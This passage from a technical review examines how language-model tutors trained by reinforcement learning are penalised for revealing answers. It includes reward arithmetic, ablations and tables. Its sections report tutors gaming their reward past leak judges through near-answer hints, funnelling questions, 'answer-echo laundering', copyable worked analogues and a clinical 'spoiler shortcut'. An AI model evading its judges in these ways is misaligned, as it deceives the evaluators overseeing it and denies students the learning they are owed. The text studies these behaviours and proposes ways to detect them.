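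EDUARDO also uses a hard reward, with a fixed penalty for failing either of two checks, but Macina and colleagues paired it with a different post-test.

### The penalty inside a GRPO group

The thresholds come from comparing average rewards. GRPO compares the rewards of dialogues about the same problem and divides the differences by the rewards' standard deviation, so the thresholds are only a guide to what training will do. The next table shows an invented group of four dialogues. In the first, the tutor gives the answer and the judges catch it. In the second, the tutor gives a hint that almost reveals the answer, and the judges miss it. In the other two, the tutor guides the student honestly, more successfully in one than in the other.

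| Dialogue | Solve rate | Verdict | Advantage at λ = 0 | At λ = 0.75 | At λ = 3 | Hard version, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling | 1.0 | Reject | +1.15 | −0.86 | −1.70 | −1.61 |
| Near-answer | 0.875 | Accept | +0.73 | +1.59 | +0.86 | +1.09 |
| Stronger guidance | 0.5 | Accept | −0.52 | +0.12 | +0.53 | +0.47 |
| Weaker guidance | 0.25 | Accept | −1.36 | −0.86 | +0.31 | +0.05 |

At λ = 0.75 the four rewards are 0.25, 0.875, 0.5 and 0.25. Their average is about 0.47 and their standard deviation about 0.26, so the near-answer's advantage is (0.875 − 0.47) ÷ 0.26, or +1.59 with unrounded inputs. This is the population standard deviation, which divides by four. Some programs divide by three, which would shrink every advantage by 13% without changing the order. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training method, lists this convention among the factors that affect GRPO's estimates.

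The push towards the near-answer more than doubled, from +0.73 to +1.59, when telling was penalized. The near-answer had been second best and is now far ahead of everything else. The weaker guidance does as badly as the telling that was caught, because both get a reward of 0.25.

At λ = 3 both guided dialogues have positive advantages, which is an improvement. The near-answer still has the highest advantage, as it does in this group at any λ above 0.125, because the judges missed it. The larger penalty also shrinks the differences between accepted dialogues, with the gap between the near-answer and the weaker guidance falling from 2.44 to 0.56. As λ grows without limit, the telling dialogue approaches −1.73 and the other three all approach +0.58, so the update hardly distinguishes good teaching from poor teaching.

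### Groups with a single verdict

If the judges accept all the dialogues in a group, no penalty applies. If they reject all of them, every reward falls by λ, and so does the average, so each reward's distance from the average and the standard deviation stay the same. In both cases, the advantages are what they would have been at λ = 0, however large λ is.

When every dialogue in a group is judged to leak the solution, subtracting the same penalty from each leaves the solve rate alone to decide the ranking, which often favours the dialogue in which the tutor revealed the most. The hard version gives every dialogue in the group a reward of −λ, so all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on what the tutor says.

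*DAPO* (2025), a training method for mathematical reasoning, discards groups whose rewards are all identical and samples more problems until the batch is full. A tutor's designer could do the same with groups whose dialogues all receive the same verdict, but this would require generating more dialogues.

Groups with mixed verdicts also become rarer as leakage falls. If the judges reject each dialogue independently with probability 29%, about 94% of groups of eight contain both verdicts. That share drops to 34% when the probability is 5%, and to 8% when it is 1%. Real leaks probably cluster on certain problems, which would make mixed groups rarer still. When Xu and colleagues retrained a tutor with TutorRL's method, most of the reduction in leakage came in the first 200 of 1,500 updates. That fits this pattern, though it may also mean there was little left for the judge to catch.

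A group with mixed verdicts doesn't guarantee a useful training signal either. Suppose the tutor gives near-answer hints in all eight dialogues and the judges catch each one with a probability of 25%. About nine groups in ten will have mixed verdicts, but the penalty will only reflect which hints the judges happened to catch.

### A separate score for leakage

In PEARL, a judge model reads the finished dialogue with the problem, the reference solution and a profile of the simulated student. It gives eight scores, for mathematical accuracy, leakage control, completeness, cognitive load, Socratic guidance, metacognition (whether the tutor gets the student to reflect), adaptivity and emotional support. A higher leakage-control score means less leakage. PEARL has no post-test and no λ.

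Chang and colleagues' rubric distinguishes full leakage from partial leakage, such as a hint so specific that the student only has to verify it. A near-answer can therefore lose part of the score, whereas a pass-or-fail judge has to either count it as a leak or let it through. The rubric allows direct explanation once the student has made enough attempts, stays stuck or explicitly asks for it. The last exemption is generous because a student can ask straight away.

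The scores then have to become one number. Adding them first and normalising the total causes two problems. Scores that vary a lot can dominate the update, and GRPO can give very different results the same advantage. Liu and colleagues illustrate the second problem with two attempts and two pass-or-fail rewards. An attempt that earns both rewards gets the same advantage over an attempt that earns neither as an attempt that earns just one. Their remedy is to normalise each reward separately, and PEARL does this for each score k:

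A_k = (r_k − group average of r_k) ÷ group standard deviation of r_k

A = (A_1 + A_2 + … + A_8) ÷ 8

Before this step, the program sets all eight scores to zero if the tutor left the lesson incomplete. It rounds each score to the nearest of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so that tiny differences don't matter. It also slightly lowers the scores of dialogues longer than the shortest complete one in the group.

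Leakage carries only an eighth of the weight. If one dialogue in a group of eight leaks and the other seven tie on leakage control, its leakage advantage is −2.65, however bad the leak, which contributes −0.33 to the total after dividing by eight. The leaking dialogue can offset this penalty if its other seven scores average just 0.38 standard deviations above the group mean. In practice, a tutor that gives answers away will probably also lose marks for Socratic guidance, so the overall penalty should be larger.

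The same method could combine a solve rate with a leak verdict. In the earlier invented group, where the tutor told the answer in two of eight conversations and hinted in six, telling would get +1.73 for student success and −1.73 for leakage. With equal weights, these cancel. With slightly more weight on leakage, training favours hints, no matter how much better the students did after being told. This makes the weight easier to set than λ, at least for leaks that the judge detects. A near-answer that the judge missed would still get the highest score for both student success and avoiding leakage.

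Gemini 3.1 Pro, an outside judge, scored PEARL's leakage control at 41.1 before training and 76.5 after. The score is an average on a 100-point scale, so 76.5 doesn't mean that 23.5% of dialogues leaked. Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.4 with only an instruction to teach Socratically.

Much of PEARL's improvement came before any reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues first trained the tutor on 193,000 dialogues in which DeepSeek-V3.2 played the tutor, then added the other components one by one. For this comparison they used PEARL's own judge, which is more lenient and gave the original model 63.8.

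| Stage | Leakage control | Rounds per dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8 | 5.3 |
| After training on example dialogues | 75.9 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without separate normalisation | 74.1 | 16.7 |
| Each score normalised separately | 84.7 | 16.4 |
| Scores rounded | 84.7 | 15.0 |
| Long dialogues penalised | 89.3 | 6.9 |

Reinforcement learning on the combined scores slightly worsened leakage, even though leakage control was one of the scores. Normalising the scores separately added 10.6 points. This is the best evidence here that the way of combining scores matters, but the tutor was trained against the same judge that measured the gain. The overall gain also appears with the outside judge, but the breakdown by component was not checked that way.

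PEARL also avoids the hardest part of the problem because it has no post-test that directly rewards the tutor for revealing the answer, although its completeness score depends partly on the student getting the answer right. Its results therefore don't show that separate normalisation would control leakage in a system like TutorRL.

### Blocking the message

SHERPA keeps the post-test on the original problem but stops the leaks it detects from affecting it. After each tutor message, a checking model evaluates every number and purely numerical expression and compares the values with the correct answer. If one matches, the student never receives the message. The tutor gets a scripted reply such as "Don't directly show me the answer", and the blocked message still counts as one of its ten turns.

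The check allows partial solutions. In the rectangle problem, the tutor could suggest factoring, supply the factored equation and state both side lengths. The check would block "10 + 16". It would also block the tutor from confirming 26 after the student had found it, because it receives only the current message and the correct answer. If applied literally, its instructions would miss an answer such as 2x + 1 because it isn't a number.

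The reward R for a dialogue is the student's solve rate afterwards minus its unaided solve rate. Each message t in dialogue i then gets its own return:

U = m · R

Here m is 1 if the message reached the student and 0 if the check blocked it, so a blocked message earns zero. To get the advantage, the program subtracts the average return of the other dialogues at the same turn, divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch, and adds small penalties for bad formatting and repetition. A blocked message's zero is below average whenever the other dialogues helped their students, but it can be above average if they left their students worse off.

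This removes the need to weigh a caught leak against the student's success, because a caught leak can't contribute to that success. However, a missed leak still earns the full reward, and the tutor can try again. If the check independently missed 5% of attempts, a tutor that tried in all ten turns would get an answer through 40% of the time. The zero return discourages repeated attempts, but much less strongly than a large λ would.

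Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 tutor with a much weaker Qwen3 student. The student solved 36% of the test problems on its own, 48.6% with the untrained tutor and 69.0% with the trained one. Two more training runs gave similar results, and the average over all three was 68.9%.

Most of that improvement has little to do with leakage. SHERPA's simulated students also have preferences, such as wanting feedback on their latest attempt or a comparison of two approaches, and a second check blocks messages that ignore them. A tutor trained with the leak check alone averaged only 52.0% across seven kinds of student, six of which had preferences that were absent from its training. For the student without preferences, the leak check alone raised accuracy from 53.2% to 63.1%, almost the same as the 63.0% from TutorRL's method on the same model.

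After training, the tutor still seems to try to give answers away. With the no-preference student, a message can fail the check only by revealing the answer or by being malformed. In the average dialogue, 83.0% of the untrained tutor's messages passed, compared with 82.5% after the full training. Dialogues became much shorter, with 1.7 accepted messages instead of 4.0, so the number of blocked messages per dialogue probably fell, and some of the blocked messages may have been harmless confirmations. Still, these figures don't show that a developer could safely remove the check after training.

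Accepted messages may also give away too much. For the same student, a single accepted message from the trained tutor raised accuracy by 28.1 points, while one from the untrained tutor lowered it by 0.7. Better teaching could explain the difference, but so could messages that work through every step except the last, since the check accepts those.

Adding a penalty for blocked messages didn't help. With a penalty of 0.25, student accuracy was 69.1%, and with 0.5 it fell to 57.5%. On MathTutorBench, the average teaching score dropped from 79.2% with no penalty to 70.6% and then 66.0%. Xu and colleagues conclude that penalties based on predefined criteria harm generalisation. But they penalised failures of both checks, including misjudging what a student wanted, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of penalising leaks.

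The zero-reward rule for blocked messages contributed less than the blocking itself. After 500 updates, tutors trained with and without the rule reached 59.5% and 58.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. The rule did shorten training dialogues from 8.1 turns to 5.0, which cut the text the tutor had to generate by about 38%.

The check can stay in place for real students only if it has a correct answer to compare against. A school platform with its own problem bank has one, but a homework helper that accepts any question would have to rely on the tutor's own solution. If that solution was wrong, the check would test for the wrong answer.

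## Recognising leaks that get past the judge

A penalty, a separate leakage score and a message filter all work only if something detects the leak. Several kinds of leak that a judge could miss appear in published transcripts or in researchers' remarks about their own training runs, but hardly anyone has counted how often they occur.

### Near-answers, one step at a time

The calculator dialogue from the TutorRL paper is the fullest published example. In the problem, a pupil pressed the square-root key instead of the squaring key and saw 9. The right answer is 6,561. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues label the dialogue a "Good Example", in which the teacher guides the student without directly giving the answer.

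The label fits the tutor's first message, which asks what the student can infer from the 9 on the display about the number the pupil entered. To answer, the student has to work backwards from a root to a square, which is the main idea in the problem.

The student replies that the number must be a perfect square, because taking the square root of a perfect square gives back the original number. The conclusion is true but doesn't identify the number, and the reason is wrong, since the square root of 81 is 9, not 81. A careful teacher would probably ask about this mistake.

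The tutor instead praises the reply, states that the original number must be 9², and asks the student to calculate it. The tutor has answered its opening question and left the student only one multiplication to do.

When the student says 81, the tutor replies that the squaring key would have shown 81. This is false, because 81 is the number the pupil typed in. The tutor then says it isn't giving the answer away and wants the student to work it out, but it has already stated the answer it asks for.

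The student says 81 again and explains that the answer should be the number the pupil originally entered. That explanation shows the mistake, because the problem asks for the square of that number. The tutor misses it and congratulates the student on figuring it out alone.

| Step | Who wrote it first |
|---|---|
| The pupil entered 9² | Tutor |
| 9² is 81 | Student |
| The squaring key would have shown 81² | Nobody |
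| 81² is 6,561 | Nobody |
| The final answer is 81 (wrong) | Tutor |

A list like this is the simplest way to find a leak that the tutor has spread over several messages. The assessor writes out the steps of a correct solution and notes who supplied each one first. In this dialogue, the student supplied one multiplication fact.

A judge might accept the dialogue because the messages are short, three of the tutor's four contain a question, and the student takes part throughout. The tutor also never presents the whole solution at once, which is mostly what TutorRL's rules forbid. A judge model might even favour the tutor for claiming that it isn't giving the answer away.

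However, the paper doesn't report how its judges ruled on this dialogue. It does show that the researchers who chose the example missed both the leak and the wrong answer.

The paper also includes a "Bad Example" on the same problem, with DeepSeek-V3 as the tutor. DeepSeek solves the whole problem itself, questions its answer of 6,561 because it seems too large, then tries again and gets the same answer. The student then restates the argument correctly. The "bad" label is fair because the tutor did all the work, but a student who trusted both tutors would pass the post-test after this example and fail it after the good one.

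Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues noticed answer fragments, such as "2+3=?", in tutors trained with a low penalty, but they don't report how many. They refer readers to two dialogues, the calculator dialogue and the equation problem that the tutor solves outright. As printed, the closest thing to a fragment in either is the request for 9², which comes from the supposedly good tutor, trained with λ at 0.75. The fragments probably exist, but readers can't tell from the paper how common they are or how large a penalty would remove them.

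Fragments of a solution are hardest to spot when a tutor gives them one after another. In an invented problem, a school buys 12 boxes of 8 pens, throws away 15 broken ones and shares the rest equally among 9 classes. The tutor asks for 12 × 8, then 96 − 15, then 81 ÷ 9. The student does every calculation and is the first to write the final answer, 9. A judge that only checks who wrote the answer first would find nothing wrong, even though the tutor chose every operation.

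One way to catch this is to show each of the tutor's questions to a model that hasn't seen the problem. If the model can answer "What is 96 − 15?", the question tests only arithmetic. This will raise false alarms when the student had already decided to subtract, so the assessor also has to check who chose the operation. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues' rubric tells human raters to count it as a leak if the tutor reveals even one of the numbers in a multiplication that the student was supposed to identify.

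### Questions that contain the step

A leading question can give away the key idea even when it leaves the student more than arithmetic to do. For example, "What do you get when you factor out x?" requires some algebra, but the student no longer has to think of factoring.

Researchers described this habit in human classrooms long before anyone trained a language model to tutor. Macina and colleagues cite Terry Wood's 1994 work on interaction in mathematics classrooms for the difference between funnelling and focusing. A teacher who funnels keeps narrowing the questions until the student has only the last piece to supply.

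Guy Brousseau, a French researcher in mathematics education, called a closely related pattern the Topaze effect, after the schoolmaster in a play by Marcel Pagnol. Topaze dictates a sentence about sheep to a weak pupil, who leaves off the plural ending because it is silent in French. Topaze then pronounces the silent letter more and more heavily until the pupil is almost certain to write it. The pupil gets the spelling right without thinking about plurals. As Brousseau described it, the teacher fixes the answer in advance and keeps making the question easier until the pupil can answer without the knowledge the question was meant to require.

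These accounts concern human teachers, so they can't show how often trained tutors do the same, but the pressure is similar. A teacher wants the student to give the right answer so that the lesson can move on, and a tutor in training is rewarded when the student does.

An excerpt from Macina and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell a hint from a leak. A student has to find the third term of a sequence that starts 2, 6 and triples each time. The untrained 27B model says that tripling 2 gives 6 and asks what to do to the 6. The trained EDUARDO tutor first asks for the second term and the rule for finding the next term, then asks what the student needs to do to 6 to find the third term. The student answers that six times three is eighteen.

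The trained tutor is better because it gets the student to state the rule. But its questions are narrow too, and their order sets out the whole method: find the last known term, find the rule and apply it. The student can answer each question without seeing why the tutor asked it. This does little harm on such an easy exercise, but on a harder problem the order of the questions may be most of the solution.

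Macina and colleagues use the excerpt to illustrate "guiding questions", which became much more common after training. If questions like these count as guidance, some of that increase could be funnelling.

In another excerpt, the student must decide which of two sequences is arithmetic. One adds 2 each time and the other multiplies by 2. EDUARDO asks for the key difference between them, so the student has to find and describe it. The untrained model explains the difference itself and tells the student to check answer B.

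A judge can easily pass a leading question because its instructions usually list questions among the signs of good tutoring. Rewriting the question as a statement makes the leak easier to see. If the rules would forbid the tutor from saying "Factor out x" at this point in the dialogue, then "Could you factor out x?" is also a leak. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) covers such questions in its definition of leakage, which includes narrowing the search so much that the learner no longer constructs the key step.

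Rewriting single questions won't catch a sequence like EDUARDO's, in which no question contains the solution. To catch one, an assessor can label every question and look for runs of narrow ones. The labelling instructions in *PIVOT* (2026), a paper on steering tutor models, would work for this. They use "focusing" for a question about the student's own idea or step, "hint/funneling" for new help that narrows the possibilities but leaves substantive work, and "prompt" for a question that leaves only one short completion. The request to calculate 9² would be a prompt. A single prompt may be harmless, but if a dialogue is made up mostly of prompts, the tutor has probably done the thinking for the student.

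### Answers the student repeats

While developing EDUARDO, Macina and colleagues found that the tutor sometimes told the student the answer and asked them to repeat it. They call this "answer-echo laundering". Their appendix mentions it in half a sentence, with no transcript or count, so it's good evidence that the behaviour occurred but doesn't show how often.

EDUARDO gives the tutor a particular incentive to do this, because the post-test hides the tutor's messages but keeps the student's. However, the calculator tutor did the same with 81, even though TutorRL doesn't hide any messages.

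Once the student has repeated an answer the tutor gave away, the rest of the dialogue looks acceptable, because nearly every leakage rule allows a tutor to confirm an answer the student has written. Only a judge that checks who gave the answer first can detect the leak.

EDUARDO's leak judge checks whether the tutor's order contains the final answer. The separate correctness judge has a rule against dictated speech that also covers other content. For example, if the tutor explains that squaring undoes a square root and then asks the student to say so, the student's message will contain a clear explanation of the method but no final answer. An assessor looking for signs of understanding might well count that explanation as evidence.

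The rule is hard to apply because teachers have good reasons to ask students to restate things. According to EDUARDO's tutor prompt, students remember what they put into their own words better than what somebody tells them. The difference is whether the student adds anything. Asking a student to summarise steps they worked out is ordinary teaching, but a student asked for a sentence the tutor has just supplied only has to copy it.

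A program can flag student messages that closely match an earlier tutor message, but it will miss many cases because a simulated student is a language model and can easily paraphrase. It is more informative to ask a follow-up question that the tutor hasn't already answered. In the calculator problem, the tutor could ask what the display would have shown if the pupil had entered 16 and pressed each key in turn. A student who had only repeated 81 couldn't copy the answer from the tutor's earlier messages.

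Macina and colleagues looked for such leaks by reading conversations and by having a separate judge score how much of the work the student did independently. They don't report those scores, which would measure the problem most directly.

An experiment in *AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) shows that a simulated student can repeat a correct answer without learning how to solve the problem. The student has an explicit record of what it knows, which might show, for example, that it has mastered addition but believes "twice as many" means two more. In 40 cases, the researchers told the student only the final answer, and it then got the problem right 82.5% of the time. When they took the answer away and tested it again, it got 7.5% right, and its record hadn't changed in any of the 40 cases.

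That result is partly built into the experiment, because a language model decides whether each piece of feedback should change the student's record, and the researchers expected a bare answer not to change it. So the experiment can't show how people learn. It does show that, at least for this student, a correct reply just after the tutor has given the answer is almost no evidence of understanding.

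### Worked analogues

A worked example of a similar problem needn't contain the answer to the student's problem, or even any of its numbers, so it can pass every check that looks for them. How much the example gives away depends on how similar the two problems are.

EDUARDO's test set contains two nearly identical problems. In one, m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0, and the student has to find m² − 2m + 1. In the other, r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0, and the student has to find r² − 5r + 10. The simulated student solves each 37.5% of the time without help.

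Suppose the student is working on the second problem and the tutor solves the first as a demonstration. The tutor explains that m² − 2m − 7 = 0 because m is a root, so m² − 2m = 7, and adding 1 gives 8. The student can now copy the solution line by line, writing that r² − 5r = 4 because r is a root, and that adding 10 gives 14.

The hard part of both problems is noticing that the root isn't needed. A student who doesn't notice has to solve the equation, get r = (5 ± √41)/2, and substitute that into the expression. A student who has seen the demonstration no longer has to spot the shortcut. In general, if r is a root of x² + bx + c = 0, then r² + br + d = d − c. The student only has to compute 10 − (−4), which is no more work than a near-answer hint leaves.

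Even with the same demonstration problem, the tutor's choice of method affects how much algebra is left for the student. Because m² − 2m + 1 equals (m − 1)², the tutor could rewrite the first equation as (m − 1)² = 8 and stop there. A student who copies that approach has to work out that r² − 5r + 10 is 3.75 more than (r − 2.5)² to get (r − 2.5)² = 10.25.

There is a strong case for teaching with worked examples. Beginners can spend all their effort searching for a method, and a solved example lets them concentrate on why each step follows. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), students learned to apply Gauss's law from complete worked solutions with questions for them to answer along the way. *The Effortless Trap* (2026), which assesses classroom uses of AI, rates worked examples on demand as a strong technique when they are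 correct and well timed. It also accepts reminding a student of a similar solved problem if this doesn't show the solution to the current one.

For the m and r problems, that proviso has little effect. A tutor that shows the solution to one has shown the solution to the other, except for the numbers. A textbook example usually has to serve a whole page of exercises, so some exercises will differ from it in ways the student must handle. But a language model can produce an almost exact copy of the student's problem at the moment the student is stuck.

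EDUARDO lets the tutor demonstrate a solution on a different example, but the tutor's and judge's instructions differ on when this is acceptable. The tutor's instructions reserve demonstrations for students who have genuinely tried and can't produce any attempt. The judge's instructions list them as acceptable without that condition. A tutor that demonstrated too early would violate its prompt but might not lose any reward.

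No one appears to have published a count of worked analogues from a tutor trained by reinforcement learning with a leakage penalty. The closest measurement comes from AdaTutor, which uses a different kind of training.

Ambati and colleagues had an untrained 7B tutor write a reply in each of six teaching styles at each point in a dialogue. After each reply, a simulated student attempted the original problem ten times. If one reply led to more correct attempts than any other, it became a training example for the new tutor. The method used no leak judge or penalty, but the definitions of all six styles rule out stating the final answer.

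The researchers also tested tutors that used only one style throughout. The table shows the percentage of problems the student solved within five tutor messages. GSM8K and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems, and ScienceQA contains multiple-choice questions in science, social science and language.

| Style | GSM8K | SVAMP | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tutoring | 4.3 | 8.5 | 14.4 |
| Asking the student to explain | 7.3 | 16.5 | 40.6 |
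| Minimal hint | 8.4 | 16.3 | 41.7 |
| Contrasting wrong and right reasoning | 23.0 | 18.8 | 54.0 |
| Breaking the next step down | 32.6 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| Explaining the rule | 48.9 | 31.3 | 50.0 |
| Worked analogue | 66.4 | 79.9 | 48.7 |

Worked analogues did far better than the alternatives on arithmetic, and the trained tutor learned to rely on them. It used one in 80.5% of its first messages on GSM8K and 82.4% on SVAMP. By the fifth message, when only students who were still stuck remained, those shares had fallen to 35.7% and 62.2%.

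On ScienceQA, where there is often no calculation to copy, worked analogues did worse than three of the other styles. The tutor trained on those questions mostly opened by breaking down a step or giving a hint.

This pattern would appear if the student were copying solutions with new numbers, but also if worked examples were simply a good way to teach arithmetic. A result on SVAMP suggests that copying doesn't fully explain the pattern. Worked analogues corrected 90.9% of the initial failures by students who lacked some knowledge, but only 70.4% of those by students with a misconception. Copying alone should help both groups about equally. The students are simulated, though, and the difference may come from how the simulator handles misconceptions.

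AdaTutor's selection process rewarded success on the same problem immediately after the tutor's message, as TutorRL's post-test does. Once stating the answer was ruled out, the arithmetic tutor ended up giving worked solutions to analogous problems. A tutor trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for revealing solutions could do the same if its judge allows them.

Such a tutor could also have a very low reported leakage rate. Ambati and colleagues had a language model check 180 replies from the single-style tutors, 30 of them in the worked-analogue style, and it found none that disclosed the correct final answer. They didn't count answers to analogous problems as disclosure. In *Leaks by Installments*, Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026) found that checks limited to a single reply or session did nothing to reduce leakage through renumbered problems.

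To find these leaks, an assessor has to compare the structure of the two solutions. The assessor can have a separate model try to solve the student's problem by following the tutor's demonstration and changing only the numbers. If that works, the demonstration left the student nothing to decide. A tutor can avoid this by choosing an example that lacks one important step the student's problem requires. If the student had to find 2r² − 10r + 3, the solved m problem would still be useful, but the student would have to notice that 2r² − 10r is twice r² − 5r before getting 2 × 4 + 3 = 11.

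The tutor could also leave gaps in the demonstration. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples* (2026) describes partly worked proofs that supply every statement but leave some of the justifications for the student to add. For the m problem, the tutor could write m² − 2m = 7 and ask why it must be true.

### Early answers in clinical teaching

Outside mathematics, a leak may be an explanation or a diagnosis, with no number to search for. In a physics example from Zhao and colleagues' rubric, the tutor explains that wind pushes sand up one side of a dune and gravity pulls it down the other before the student has worked this out. A judge has to recognise that idea however the tutor phrases it.

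*ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same incentive in medical teaching. The tutor leads simulated ward rounds, in which a group of medical students discusses a patient and works towards a diagnosis. Early experiments used rewards that emphasised whether the group eventually reached the correct diagnosis. The tutor learned to reveal it too soon, which the researchers call the "spoiler shortcut". The group got the right answer but had less chance to examine the evidence or discuss what was uncertain.

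The final reward uses fixed checks and judge models to score the structure of the tutor's output, its analysis of each student and of the group, and the accuracy and safety of its medical content. One item is whether the tutor's guidance is an open-ended question for the whole group rather than a statement or an answer. The reward has no item for reaching the diagnosis.

A tutor that announces the diagnosis should therefore lose marks on that item, but it can still avoid the heaviest penalty. He and colleagues replace the whole reward with −15 when the tutor gets medical facts wrong, gives unsafe guidance or breaks the required output format, and a tutor can reveal the diagnosis without doing any of these. The remedy probably works mainly because it stops rewarding the tutor when the students name the right disease.

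Leading questions could still get past the judge. A tutor that asks "Could a clot in the lung explain both the breathlessness and the swollen leg?" has named the diagnosis and linked it to the evidence. The item requires an open-ended question, so a careful judge should mark this one down, but a judge that mainly checks whether the tutor asked a question might not.

He and colleagues don't report how many spoilers there were before or after the change. When they removed the group of items that includes the one about questions, the teaching strategy score fell from 8.33 to 7.95 out of 10 on one set of cases and from 8.41 to 8.04 on another. That group also covers formatting and how well the tutor summarises the discussion, so the drop can't be attributed to spoilers alone.

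Another of their experiments tested whether the tutor could correct a mistaken student without giving the diagnosis away. They gave one student in each group of four an error, such as a false medical fact or a premature conclusion, and ran 300 cases. The tutor succeeded 88.5% of the time. But a case counted as a success if the student admitted the error and revised the statement in the next turn, which a tutor could achieve by stating the correction.

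In medicine, a tutor is sometimes right to state the correction. He et al. found that when they rewarded a friendly tone, the tutor sometimes softened or avoided corrections, even after a student had made a dangerous inference. A leak judge for clinical teaching would need an exception for such cases, or it would penalise the tutor for interrupting a student who was about to recommend something harmful.

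## Choosing how strong the penalty should be

The right penalty weight depends on the tutor, the student and the judge, so a designer has to train tutors at several weights and compare them. For TutorRL, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained the same 7B model at a series of penalty weights, tested each tutor on the 500 held-out problems, and counted leaks with their separate test judge.

### What happened as the penalty rose

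| Setting | Gain in solve rate (points) | Conversations with a leak | Teaching score | Gain left after subtracting copying (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained tutor | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 | about 0 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 | about 0 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 | 21 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 | 21 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 | 17 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 | 23 |
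| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 | 19 |
| Hard version, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% | 4.2 | 10 |
| No reward for solving | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 | 6 |

The teaching score comes from a separate model that rates how well a tutor's messages guide a student, and higher is better. The researchers used it only for testing. In the last row, they dropped the solve rate from the reward, so only the judges' verdicts counted.

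Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 gave the best trade-off. It reduced leakage by 64 points and gain by about 5, or 12 points of leakage for every point of gain. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 reduced leakage by another 20 points and gain by nearly 10, a ratio of about two to one. The tutor with no reward for solving leaked only 2 points less than the tutor at λ = 1.5, and its gain was almost 14 points lower.

Some of that lost gain came from students copying leaked answers, not from teaching. As calculated earlier, a tutor that only stated its own answers would raise the solve rate by about 41 points. The last column assumes that each leaked conversation contributed 41 points and subtracts the leaked conversations' contribution from the overall gain. At λ = 0.5, leaks in 25.1% of conversations would account for about 10 of the 30.9 points, leaving 21.

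On this estimate, the remaining gain stays at around 20 points from λ = 0.5 to λ = 1.5, so most of the student's loss in that range would come from having fewer answers to copy. The estimate is crude, since leaks probably cluster on certain problems and some leaked answers are wrong, but the pattern hardly changes if a leak is worth 30 points instead of 41. The drop under the hard version is different, because the tutor seems to have become less useful even when it wasn't leaking.

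The remaining 20 points may still include near-answer hints that the judge did not flag. The fall from 89.5% to 25.1% shows that the tutor announced solutions far less often, but the student may not have been doing much more of the problem-solving.

The first drop is about as large as the deterrence arithmetic predicts. The untrained tutor's honest guidance added almost nothing to the student's solve rate, which was about 25% without a leak and about 66% with one. If the judges caught 95% of outright telling and wrongly rejected 5% of honest conversations, any λ above roughly 0.46 would make telling the worse option for the tutor. Both rates are invented, but they put the threshold just below the smallest penalty that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried.

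### One run per setting

Leakage doesn't fall steadily in the table. It drops to 10.6% at λ = 0.75, rises to 18.4% at 1.0, then falls again.

Chance variation in the test conversations can't easily explain the rise. With one conversation for each of the 500 problems, the standard error of a leakage rate p is √(p(1 − p) ÷ 500). This is 1.4 points at 10.6% and 1.7 points at 18.4%, so the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points. The gap of 7.8 points is about 3.5 standard errors. The teaching score also dips at λ = 1.0, so the tutor trained at that setting was probably worse than the one trained at 0.75.

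This is more likely due to variation between training runs, since it would be strange if the larger penalty had caused it. Even with identical settings, two runs train on different conversations and reinforce different habits early on. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues mention in their limitations that simulated conversations add variance and can make training unstable. But they report only one result per setting, without repeated runs or error bars, so readers can't tell from the paper how large this variation is.

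If λ = 0.75 and λ = 1.0 produce the same leakage on average, the 7.8-point gap between them suggests a standard deviation between runs of about 5 points. This estimate is very rough because it comes from a single pair of runs, and that pair looked odd. Still, if the true figure is even half as large, differences of a few points between neighbouring settings are not meaningful.

Raising λ above 1 should also have less effect. A solve rate can't exceed 1, so once λ reaches 1, a rejected conversation can't get a higher reward than an accepted one, apart from the small bonuses and penalties for form. Raising λ further spreads the rewards out without changing their order. Yet leakage fell from 18.4% at λ = 1.0 to 5.4% at 1.5. Either the spacing between rewards has a large effect, or the run at 1.0 happened to leak more than usual.

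The gains are also noisy. The standard error of the difference between two gains could be as much as 3 points, so the recovery from 24.7 at λ = 1.0 to 29.1 at λ = 1.25 may be due to chance.

Other comparisons in the paper are just as erratic. Private reasoning, which helped under the hard version, lowered the gain from 21.2 to 17.0 points at λ = 1.5. On MathTutorBench, the tutor at λ = 1.25 did better than the one at 0.75 in every test of teaching responses, even though it leaked more in conversation. In one of these tests, the scoring model scored the λ = 1.25 tutor's reply higher than a human teacher's 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the tutor at 0.75.

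Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe their tutors as lying on a Pareto frontier, meaning that no other tutor beats them on both gain and leakage. This is a fair description of the overall shape, but the tutor at λ = 0.75 beat the one at 1.0 on both. The huge difference between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 is surely real, and the one between 0.5 and 1.5 probably is. The order of the three settings between 0.5 and 1.5 is unknown.

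The original paper singles out a penalty strength of λ = 0.75 as balanced, and at least one later group adopted it. It is a reasonable starting point for designers, but the evidence for it comes from a single run.

### The same penalty with other tutors

Lee, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically*, kept λ at 0.75 and varied how the tutor reasons in private. Their method is called PedagogicalRL-Thinking. It uses TutorRL's problem selection, student model and reward, then adds a term for the quality of the tutor's reasoning:

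r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) · 0.75 + (r_think − 0.6) · 0.3

A judge scores the tutor's private reasoning between 0 and 1. This score, r_think, depends partly on whether the tutor considers what the student might misunderstand. The new term can add at most 0.12 to the reward or subtract at most 0.18, so it's small next to the penalty.

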